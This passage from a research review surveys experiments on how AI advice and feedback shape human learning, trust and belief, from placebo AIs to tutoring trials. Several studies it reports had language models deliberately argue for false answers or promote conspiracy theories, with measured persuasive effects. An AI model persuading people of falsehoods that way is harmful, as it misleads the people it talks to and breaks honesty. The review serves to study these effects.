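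False feedback can also help. In an experiment for the same thesis, Shibata asked people to judge whether two striped patterns, shown one after the other, were the same or slightly different. Each group had 12 people, who did 30 blocks of 40 trials in about an hour. Most groups saw a score after each block. Participants who saw their real scores improved from about 65% correct to about 84%.

Several other groups saw scores that Shibata had made up in advance. When the invented scores rose at the usual rate, about 0.7 percentage points per block, people learned about as well as those who saw real scores. When the scores rose by almost one percentage point per block, people's sensitivity improved faster than with real scores. Sensitivity also ended up higher in one of these groups, whose invented scores fluctuated less from block to block. Scores that rose unusually slowly did no measurable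 harm. The groups did not differ in their criterion.

No participant realised that some of the scores were false. When Shibata asked 72 participants afterwards what they had noticed, five mentioned the feedback. Two of them had seen their real scores, and the other three said, after hearing how the experiment worked, that they hadn't realised theirs were false.

An inflated score can't teach anyone what to look for in a striped pattern, and even a real score doesn't show which of the 40 answers were wrong. Shibata's explanation is that the visual system learns from the patterns themselves, and that feedback only affects how fast. In this model, the brain estimates how quickly it is improving by combining its own expectation with the latest rise in the score:

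estimate = expected rise + K × (rise in score − expected rise)

K = uncertainty of the expectation ÷ (uncertainty of the expectation + noise in the scores)

Both the uncertainty and the noise are variances. If someone expects to gain 0.7 points per block, the score rises by 1 point, and K is one half, the new estimate is 0.85 points. A higher estimate speeds up learning, and steadier scores bring K closer to 1, so the inflated scores count for more. This would explain why the group with the steadier scores did best. Shibata had to add an optimistic bias to explain why slowly rising scores did no harm. The bias gives less weight to gains that are smaller than expected. With only 12 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest harm.

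*Augmented Hebbian reweighting (2010)*, a study of how feedback and training difficulty interact, credits Herzog and Fahle with the earlier proposal that feedback controls how fast people learn without teaching them the content.

False feedback that discourages people can also improve their performance. In *Motivation and Intelligence Drive Auditory Perceptual Learning*, people spent 600 trials trying to tell apart two tones that were in fact identical, so there were no right answers. One group saw "correct" on 90% of trials, another on 10%, and a third received no feedback. Before and after this training, everyone took a test with tones that did differ, and only the 10% group improved significantly. Perhaps these people listened harder because they thought they were doing badly.

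Shibata's participants did best with flattering feedback, whereas these listeners did best with discouraging feedback. The tasks differed in too many ways to tell which kind is generally more effective, and neither experiment directly shows whether effort, expectation or something else caused the improvement. But in both, people became better at telling things apart after feedback that contained no information about how to do so.

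A rise in sensitivity may therefore not show learning. A loan officer's d′ might rise only because an AI's comments startled her into reading applications more closely. To rule that out, a bank would have to give some officers sham feedback that sounded as encouraging or alarming as the AI's.

### An AI that does nothing

People may also perform better simply because they believe an AI is helping them. Researchers test this with a sham AI that does nothing but that participants believe is supporting them. The method comes from medicine, where patients sometimes feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient.

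*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (2022)* describes two such experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles either with no support or with what they thought was an AI that adapted the task to them. Those who thought they had AI support expected to do better, and afterwards they still thought it had helped. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this may only be because people who are good at puzzles expect to do well.

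Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect on performance itself in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*. They asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed up for a twentieth of a second. Participants were told that an AI would adjust the pace to their stress levels, measured by electrodes on their fingers. Everyone did half of the trials with the AI supposedly "active" and half with it "inactive", but the pace was random throughout.

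People were right 90.07% of the time with the sham AI on and 89.35% with it off, and they took 604 and 611 milliseconds to answer, respectively. That 7-millisecond difference was smaller than the 23 milliseconds that practice cut from response times between the first half of the experiment and the second. In their predictions and later estimates, people credited the AI with about 13 extra correct answers in every 200, when the real difference was one or two.

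Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. According to the model, participants gathered evidence faster when they thought the AI was on, and required slightly more of it before answering. This suggests that they were concentrating harder and not just trading accuracy for speed. It is less clear that their belief in the AI was the cause, because only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in it, and the effect was no weaker among the doubters.

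Half of the participants had read that the AI worsened people's performance and raised their stress, but they still expected it to help. The researchers repeated this part online with 90 people, about half of whom had to answer questions about the negative description correctly before they could continue. Even these people expected to be faster and to perform better overall with the AI, although they no longer expected to get more answers right. So researchers can't rely on a warning that an AI is poor to remove the effects of expectation from an experiment.

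*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) later found no effect on performance. In the experiment, 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one condition they believed that an AI was predicting and smoothing their movements, and in another that it was also reading signals from a sensor under their left hand. The researchers staged a minor setup error to make this convincing.

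Before using the mouse, the students rated from 1 to 7 how well they expected to do. Their average rating was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each supposed AI. Their scores on a combined measure of speed and accuracy were almost the same in all three conditions (5.54, 5.57 and 5.60). The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could well have missed one as small as the one Kloft and colleagues reported.

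In interviews, many of the students nevertheless described the mouse with predictive AI as smoother or faster. One liked not having to make such large hand movements. People can report an AI influence that doesn't exist, as these students did, or overlook a real one, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

Expectation therefore seems able to explain at most small gains in speed or accuracy in tasks like these. It can't explain why people in the dots experiment drifted to the right with one algorithm and not with the others, since they believed all three were trained AIs. But none of the sham AIs commented on anyone's decisions, and people may react much more strongly to detailed criticism of their own work than to hearing that an AI is adjusting the pace of a letter task.

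### From dots and letters to loans

In the dots experiment, people made their own estimates between the algorithm's answers, so the estimates show what people had absorbed so far, but not what they would have kept once the algorithm was gone. Glickman and Sharot say that further research is needed on how long the bias lasts. Vicente and Matute removed the AI before testing people again, which comes closer to testing whether an error persists.

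The biased algorithm's mistake was also unusually easy to learn. It always guessed too high, so people who took it seriously only had to raise their own estimates a bit. An AI that reviews loans might instead be right about salaried applicants and wrong about the self-employed. To learn that error, a loan officer would have to work out a rule from scattered examples. That difficulty might protect her from the error, or she might arrive at an even worse rule.

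She would also have far fewer chances to learn. Participants in the faces experiment saw 300 of the AI's answers, each within seconds of giving their own. She gets one message a quarter about hundreds of loans she may hardly remember. But her message might include reasons, which the algorithms in these experiments didn't give. Someone who sees only "73%" can't judge whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Explanations could either help people reject a false assessment or make it more persuasive. Jones and colleagues have studied chatbots that argue for both true and false conclusions.

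Perceptual skills may be a poor model for this kind of learning because they can be very narrow. Shibata explains that someone who has learned through long practice to distinguish two similar directions of motion can fall back to beginner's level when the dots move the opposite way. A loan officer who learned from car loans why heavy debts lead to default could apply that knowledge to a mortgage, but watching dots gives people very little of that kind to understand.

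## Experiments that take the AI away and test people on new cases

Glickman and Sharot measured what people had picked up from an algorithm while it was still answering on every trial. To find out what people keep, researchers have to take the AI away. In the usual experiment, participants decide some cases alone (the pre-test), practise with the AI, and then decide new cases alone (the unaided test).

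The final test cases have to be new because a loan officer who remembers that the AI rated a loan as risky can repeat that verdict without knowing any more about risk. How much they differ from the practice cases also matters. If she practised on car loans, more car loans would test near transfer, to cases much like the ones she has seen, while mortgages would test far transfer, to cases that look different but require the same skill.

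Researchers also need a control group that goes through the same stages without the AI, so they can account for the effects of practice and tiredness. They should assign people to the groups at random.

Most experiments test people without the AI within minutes, when they still remember its comments and may be tired. If the test comes a day or a month later, both the memory and the tiredness have had time to fade.

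### An error that outlasts the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants looked at simulated tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark or, for half of the participants, if most were light. Everyone first practised until they could apply the rule.

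Some participants then saw a label from a supposed AI, "positive" or "negative", above each sample. The labels were correct except on samples with 40% dark cells, which were negative but always labeled positive.

In the second of three experiments, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI, which misclassified ten of them, while 99 people classified the same samples alone. Both groups then classified 25 more without the AI. In the third experiment, 98 people classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, and 99 people did the same in the opposite order. The table shows how often people misjudged the samples that the AI always got wrong.

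| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI first | 35% (with AI) | 18% (without AI) |
| Experiment 2, never any AI | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3, AI first | 37% (with AI) | 33% (without AI) |
| Experiment 3, AI second | 7% (without AI) | 37% (with AI) |

In the third experiment, people who had just had the AI taken away misjudged an average of about 3.3 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 among people who hadn't used it yet. In the second experiment, which had only five critical samples in the unaided phase, the averages were about 0.9 and 0.25.

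These mistakes almost certainly came from the AI. Samples with 60% dark cells are just as hard to judge as samples with 40%, but the AI had labelled the 60% samples correctly. People who had used the AI misjudged only 1% or 2% of those samples once it was gone. If they had become tired or careless, they would have misjudged both kinds of sample.

The unaided phases also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and were of a type the AI had never labelled. People who had practised with the AI classified more of these samples in the direction of its error than people who had not (2.9 of five against 2.2 in the second experiment, and 3.7 against 2.7 in the third). Some participants seem to have shifted their criterion, calling a sample positive when clearly fewer than half of its cells were dark, and to have applied this lower cut-off to a type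 of sample they had never seen.

Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations. People may have needed time to start examining the samples properly again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. If they only needed time, their errors should have declined during the unaided phase. In the third experiment, errors didn't differ significantly between the first and second halves of that phase, which makes it more likely that people had learned a new rule.

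In the second experiment, 58% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes, and in the third, about 81% of all participants said so. Some of them evidently adopted its error anyway.

The paper describes the influence as long-term, but the unaided phase came immediately after the phase with the AI, so the experiments can't show whether the error would have lasted until the next day. The AI also gave its label before people decided, so the label was advice rather than feedback on a decision. Copying a label takes less effort than learning from a comment on a finished decision, and a comment might have left a weaker habit. Still, these people knew the correct rule and could see the evidence, yet they kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was removed.

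### A month with a fact-checking chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, studied people who judged first and heard from the AI afterwards. In three sessions over a month, 67 participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, judged them again, and then judged four new items alone.

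The chatbot argued with people who had been wrong and reinforced the judgement of people who had been right. The researchers had removed the items it misclassified in testing, so its feedback was reliable. People who started with a wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average.

When people judged new items alone after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. The paper concludes that AI may weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run.

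That conclusion is hard to support because the study had no control group, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. If people had judged news for a month without a chatbot, their accuracy might have fallen as much from boredom. The researchers also divided a pool of only 49 items among the sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot.

The scores from the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, since two weeks had passed since the previous conversation. Compared with week 0, they were 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Neither change was statistically significant, but the uncertainty range for the week 4 change runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so it doesn't rule out a real decline. A rough calculation from the published figures also suggests that the 6.8-point fall in scores before the conversations is not clearly different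 from the 15.3-point fall in scores after them.

Nearly all of the decline after the conversations came from fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. If people had only become more willing to call items real, they should have got more of the real ones right, unless they were already getting nearly all of them right. So they may have become worse at telling real from fake, at least for the rest of the session. But the same pattern would have appeared if the fakes shown after the conversations were harder to spot.

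The study therefore gives little reason to blame the chatbot for a loss of skill. It gives better evidence that three sessions of accurate and persuasive feedback did not visibly improve people's unaided judgement. Even so, 18 of the 67 participants started out sceptical but came to trust the AI, and some of them said it had taught them to spot fakes.

### Help that replaces practice

Studies with control groups give better evidence that using AI can leave people worse off. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people worked on reading problems with an AI and 83 worked without one. Everyone then did three final problems without AI. Those who had used it earlier solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others. The AI users also skipped more problems, so they may have been both less able and less willing to try.

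*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with nearly a thousand students learning mathematics. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions at a high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to protect learning, and some with no AI.

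Students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI. After the researchers took the chatbot away, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues found that students had tried to use it as a "crutch". The protective version raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later harm.

This second chatbot gave hints without giving away the answer. Students who used it improved greatly during practice, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the test than those who had practised alone. The safeguards seem to have prevented harm without adding any learning. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had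 learned.

In both experiments the AI helped people while they were still working on a problem. Feedback on a finished answer doesn't replace practice in the same way, because the person has already produced an answer. People ought to learn more from this kind of feedback, but whether they do depends on what it contains.

### Explanations with and without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, compared several ways of giving people the same explanation. Participants looked at two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Every fact came up three times with different meals: first in a pre-test, then for practice, and finally in an unaided test. The researchers scored learning as

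(final accuracy − initial accuracy) ÷ (1 − initial accuracy)

so someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct has closed half the gap to a perfect score and gets 0.5. (When people got worse, they divided the change by initial accuracy instead.) In each of three experiments, with 221 to 268 people, the researchers compared an AI with two kinds of ordinary feedback. One was a bare verdict, "Correct" or "Not quite", and the other was a verdict followed by an explanation.

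| Help from the AI during practice | Learning with the AI | Learning from a bare verdict | Learning from a verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, before deciding | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Recommendation and explanation, after a first decision | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only, before deciding | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

When the AI recommended a meal and explained why, people made better choices during practice but learned no more than they did from a bare verdict. When it gave only the explanation, people had to work out for themselves which meal it supported, and they both made better choices and learned more. This third experiment showed the same pattern when it was repeated with new participants.

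The second row is the most puzzling and matters most for decision feedback. People who decided first learned a lot when they then saw a verdict on their decision and an explanation, but nothing extra when they then saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Both groups received the same kind of explanation at the same point, and it was always correct.

One difference is that the verdict was definitive, whereas the instructions said that the AI was right "most of the time but not always". People could also still change their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation, so they may have used it to decide whether to switch and paid little attention to the reasons. Gajos and Mamykina add that people may take an explanation more seriously when they think it comes from a human expert. These experiments don't show which difference mattered, but they suggest that an AI's comment on a decision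 can be accurate, well explained and well timed without teaching people anything.

The learning was modest in scope. Someone who learned that avocados are fatty only had to recognise an avocado in another meal, and the study took a median of six minutes. The explanation-only design also helped people more if they said they enjoy hard thinking. They scored 0.39, and the rest scored 0.26.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

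Hiding the AI's recommendation may not be necessary. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, kept it and changed what the explanation said. They asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

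When the AI chose pilates for Natalie, an ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of that choice. A contrastive explanation compared it with the exercise a person would probably have picked. People shown this version read that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted people's choices with a simple model they had trained on the answers of people who had done the task without AI.

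Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with one type of help or none, and then five more alone. The learning score is the share of correct answers in the last five, adjusted for how well each person did in the first five.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Learning score |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the choice people usually make | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, after deciding | 0.43 |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 0.41 |
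| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| No AI | 0.32 |

The gap between 0.47 and 0.39 was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question out of five. The contrast with people's usual choice also did better than the contrast with a random exercise, but chance could fairly easily explain that difference. So it is less certain that predicting people's mistakes caused the improvement.

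In the second row, decision feedback, people chose an exercise and the AI then explained why it recommended a different one, or why their choice was good if it matched the recommendation. They learned significantly more than people without AI, but not significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. They learned about as much as people who saw the contrast before deciding, but felt less competent. Across everyone who used the AI, feeling competent had no correlation with learning.

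The AI was wrong in four of the 14 tasks, and it always suggested the mistake that people were most likely to make. People followed these wrong suggestions more than half the time, whichever explanation they saw. They were right in only 14% of these tasks, compared with 29% for people without AI. People can therefore learn from an AI overall and still accept its errors along the way. A score based on all five final tasks can't show whether they kept making some of those errors.

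### Feedback on how people plan

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) gave people feedback on how they reached their decisions. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps and collected the reward at each stop. The rewards were hidden, but participants could pay one dollar of game money to click on a stop and reveal its reward, so their clicks showed how they were planning.

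Rewards ranged from −4 to +4 at the first stop and from −48 to +48 at the last. Software computed the best way of planning, which was to inspect the possible last stops first and head for the first +48 found. People who started by inspecting the nearest stops wasted money on rewards that hardly mattered.

After every click, the software compared its value with that of the best available step:

loss = value of the best step − value of the step taken

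People who made a poor click had to wait, with longer waits for greater losses, while the software highlighted the stops they should have inspected. A second group received the same kind of delay and message, but only about their first move, such as "You should have moved left". A third group practised without feedback. After ten practice rounds, everyone played alone.

Callaway and colleagues ran this comparison several times, with different people and final tests. On their scale, choosing a path at random scores 0 and planning as well as possible, or nearly so, scores 100.

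| Unaided test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, straight away | 94 | 74 | 77 |
| Longer flight-planning task, straight away | 75 | 57 | 58 |
| Longer flight-planning task, a day later | 81 | 49 | 58 |
| Road trip with hotel searches, straight away | 52 | 49 | 44 |

The first test had about 50 people per group, and the second had about 100. The third experiment also started with about 100 per group, and similar shares of each group came back the next day. The third experiment is one of the few direct tests of retention after AI feedback, and the benefit was still there after 24 hours.

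People learned nothing from feedback on their moves, although it was accurate and included the right answer. One reason is that the best direction changed every round, so knowing that "left" was right in one round didn't help in the next. The software also judged each move using rewards the person hadn't uncovered, so someone who had planned well could still be told they had gone the wrong way.

Telling the loan officer "You should have declined this one" gives her feedback on a single decision, while telling her "You looked at the salary and stopped before checking the debts" gives her feedback on how she decides, which she can use on the next application.

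Transfer weakened as the tasks grew less alike. In the road trip task, people searched for cheap hotels on the way to a city with an airport. Prices varied most in the airport cities, so the best strategy was again to start at the end. The researchers had also prompted people to think about how the lesson of the web might apply to a road trip. Even so, people trained on planning checked an airport hotel first in 46% of rounds, against 39% after feedback on moves or no feedback. Their final scores were not significantly better than those of people who had received feedback on moves. *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition* describes a similar limit for AI tutoring, where gains are clearest on problems within the same skill and effects are weak after a change of topic or a delay.

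A further experiment tested the delay penalty and the information separately and together. Average scores were 76 with neither, 78 with only the delays, 72 with only the information, and 88 with both, so only the combination helped. This is some evidence against the idea that the feedback merely startled people into concentrating, since the delays alone could have done that.

People learned the strategy better than they learned when to use it. In a follow-up, they kept planning backwards in an environment where this was not especially effective, though it did no particular harm. Callaway and colleagues think this problem needs solving before anyone uses such tutors in the real world. With the tissue samples, people also applied a rule to cases it didn't fit, but there it did more harm.

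### What the designs that taught have in common

In each successful design, people received something they could use on new cases, such as a fact about avocados, a reason to prefer one exercise to another, or an order in which to look things up. Answers to individual cases, like "left" in the spider's web, were useful only for those cases.

Even when the content is good, people need a reason to work through it. They have one if they can't answer without the content, or if it challenges the choice they were about to make. The explanations that didn't teach people about meals contained the same facts as the ones that did, and highlighting the right stops in the web didn't help without a penalty.

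It may also help if the AI gives advice less often. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked people to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. People gave their own prediction first. In one group, the AI then offered its estimate only when a model predicted that it was likely to help. Measured against what the defendants had actually done, 62% of this group's first predictions were at least as accurate as the AI's, compared with 58% for people who always saw the AI's estimate, 57% for people who saw it at random times, and 52% for people who never saw it. People made these first predictions between rounds of advice, so the results don't show how much of any improvement they would have kept without the AI.

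None of these experiments compared accurate with inaccurate feedback. The facts about meals and the feedback on planning were always correct, and the exercise AI made the same share of mistakes for everyone who used it. The results show that feedback can improve later decisions through its content, but not that people would have resisted an equally well-presented false claim, such as one about avocados.

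### Checking as a possible explanation

Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a model of why only some help teaches people. In the model, people see an AI's verdict while judging whether evidence supports a claim, then read a correct explanation from another source. For example, the claim might be about people who rarely exercise, while the only trial studied athletes. Someone who asks whether the trial studied the right people has made a check, even if they reach the wrong conclusion, whereas someone who copies the AI's verdict has not.

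In the model, people always check if the task requires it. Otherwise, they check less often the more reliable they think the AI is. They form that opinion from what they have heard about the AI and what they have seen:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) ÷ (κ + verdicts seen)

Here κ is the number of observed verdicts that would carry as much weight with a person as the AI's stated accuracy. If κ is 10 and someone hears that the AI is right 80% of the time, then after seeing ten correct verdicts they will estimate its accuracy at (8 + 10) ÷ 20, or 90%.

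Each check strengthens the person's memory of the rule by one unit. Reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit. The memory fades, but more slowly if the checks were spread out.

So an AI that is always right could teach people less than one that makes mistakes, because people stop checking it. Even a false warning that a perfect AI makes mistakes should help, except where the task already forces people to check. In Trattner's simulations, simulated people checked 16% of claims when they believed the AI was always right, 40% when they had only been told that it made mistakes, and 57% when it really made them. A warning alone raised unaided accuracy 90 days later by a median of 2.4 percentage points compared with practice with an AI that people believed was always right. Real errors raised it by 3.6 points, and a task that people couldn't answer without checking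 raised it by 5.8. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and include no data on real people's learning.

The model fits some of the evidence well. Students who can get the answer from a chatbot don't need to check anything, while students who get only hints still have to do some of the work. People who get an explanation without a recommendation have to apply the explanation themselves. But people who chose a meal before seeing the AI's recommendation had also made their own attempt, and they learned nothing extra from the explanation that followed. Trattner places that result outside the model because the explanation came from the AI and people hadn't yet found out whether they were right. That boundary is reasonable for a theory, but it excludes most AI feedback on everyday decisions, where the AI gives both the verdict and the reasons and nobody else confirms either.

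The model also assumes that everyone reads the same explanation, so it can't explain why contrastive explanations of exercises worked better than ordinary ones. A warning that an AI makes mistakes might only make people more suspicious. Trattner also simulated this effect, and general caution made people reject or suspend judgement on more claims, including well-supported ones, even when a claim called for a rule they had never practised. Real learning should improve judgements only where the practised rules apply.

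## Chatbots that argue for true and for false conclusions

Researchers have told chatbots to argue for a given answer, true or false, to test whether an AI's reasons help people catch its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated how sure they were. One question asked which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size. In the first two experiments, students got 49% of the questions right, no better than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again.

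In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to say false things. Over four discussions, it built a record of being always right, right half the time, or never right. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer.

### Following an adviser that has always been wrong

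The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each discussion, but the 128 in the second never saw it. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the students had been very unsure about.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The researchers randomly chose which students would see the correct answers. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students were 95% sure of these answers on average, and anyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a false one. The table shows how many switched after talking to the chatbot.

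| Fifth question | Adviser's record so far | Correct answers shown | Correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Student was unsure | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Student was unsure | Never right | 61% | 89% |
| Student was confidently right | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Student was confidently right | Never right | 21% | 48% |

Students relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong if they were shown the correct answers. If they weren't, four wrong answers in a row had no clear effect on their reliance, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Even students who had seen the adviser be wrong four times followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure, although the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

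Among students who had seen the correct answers, and so knew the adviser had got four questions right, 67% then switched to its wrong answer on a question they had answered correctly and with near certainty. Only 38% of those who hadn't seen the correct answers did the same. Seeing the answers taught people how good the adviser had been, which protected them from a bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a good one's first mistake. Their trust was reasonable, since an adviser with a perfect record usually deserves more of it.

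In Kovach and colleagues' experiment, telling people how often an AI was right hardly affected how they used its advice. Seeing an adviser make mistakes evidently has more effect than reading its accuracy rate. Jones and colleagues found little sign that people gradually come to trust a chatbot as it proves reliable. Trust was high from the first discussion, and people mostly lost it when they saw the chatbot get things wrong.

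Students who never saw the correct answers still noticed some of the adviser's errors. In the second experiment's first four discussions, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they also rated the always-right adviser as less often mistaken. Yet on the fifth question, they followed both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

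These figures measure how far people relied on advice, not whether they got better at physics, because the researchers recorded answers straight after each conversation and never tested people unaided on new questions. In the first experiment, 51% of answers to the fifth question were right before the discussion and 47% after it. The useful thing people learned from the correct answers was how much to trust this adviser, which wouldn't help them answer a new question without the adviser.

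### When true claims had an advantage

If people can recognise a bad argument, a chatbot should persuade them more often when it is right. Jones and colleagues looked for this advantage across all four experiments, using only discussions in which the truth of the chatbot's claim was unrelated to its record. The size of the advantage depended on how confident people had been in their first answer. It was only about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident, compared with about 17 points among those who were 90% confident.

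Nearly all of this advantage came from people who had been right. According to the researchers' model, 82% of people who were right and 50% confident would switch, compared with 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Among people who had been wrong, the figure fell only from 83% to 77% between the same confidence levels. Knowledge therefore seems to give some protection against a false argument, but confidence is a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

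In the third experiment, about half of the students didn't have a conversation and instead got a hint, a single message that named the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Students who saw the correct answers learned from the hints' record too. When the source had always been right, 25% followed it, compared with 6% when it had always been wrong. Among those who didn't see the answers, the figures were 19% and 16%.

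True hints were no more persuasive than false ones. In the first four rounds, among students who weren't shown the correct answers, 25% of those who disagreed with a true hint switched to it, compared with 32% for false hints. In conversations, 81% switched to true answers and 48% to false ones. The reasons seem to have made both true and false answers more persuasive than an answer given without reasons, but also to have given people who knew something about the question a better chance of spotting a false claim.

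The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone they advised saw the correct answers. Across all five discussions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. On the last question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record made little difference.

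On the last question, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for a true answer and 33% when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers were least successful when they had to defend a false answer that they had rejected at the start. They also often undermined their case for a true answer by making false statements, which they did in 35% of those conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Jones and colleagues raise the possibility that more skilful persuaders depend less on being right. If so, noticing weak arguments may protect people less as chatbots improve, though the experiment didn't establish that arguing for the truth helped GPT-5 less than it helped the human advisers.

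### When people are paid to be right

Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may not have thought very hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for accuracy in a quiz of ten two-option questions. They instructed the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question.

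People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. False arguments lowered scores slightly more (15.1 percentage points) than true ones raised them (12.2), but scores had more room to fall because most people already knew the right answer. True arguments removed about two-fifths of the errors people would otherwise have made, while false ones overturned about a fifth of their correct answers. People were therefore more readily persuaded by true arguments than by false ones, but a chatbot that was wrong half the time would still have left them with slightly lower scores than no chatbot.

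People also became warier as the quiz went on, apparently without seeing any correct answers. They followed Claude's false advice less often, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their use of its true advice didn't change significantly. After staying at least 80% sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, people followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Those who had resisted a human persuader in the same way showed no such difference, which suggests that stubbornness or knowledge alone doesn't explain the gap.

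This is hard to reconcile with Jones and colleagues' finding that, without correct answers, people trusted a consistently wrong adviser as much as before. The payment may have made people more alert, or they may have needed more than five questions. The quiz also mixed true and false advice, so people could notice the contrast. Whatever the reason, a drop of 1.6 points per question would do little to protect someone who asks a chatbot about something only once.

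### For and against the same conspiracy theory

In Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The study included only people who gave ratings between 25 and 75. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, usually for five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

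The table shows how far people's ratings moved in the direction the chatbot was arguing. Each of the first three rows comes from a separate experiment, and the other rows all come from a fourth.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
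| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were free to invent evidence, false arguments worked about as well on average as true ones. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often persuaded people that it might have some truth to it.

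A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory when instructed to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case in favour. The instruction to use only true claims had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-4o. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and when it did, it was only 64% as effective as the ordinary version. Arguments against conspiracy theories lost little, if any, effectiveness under the same restriction.

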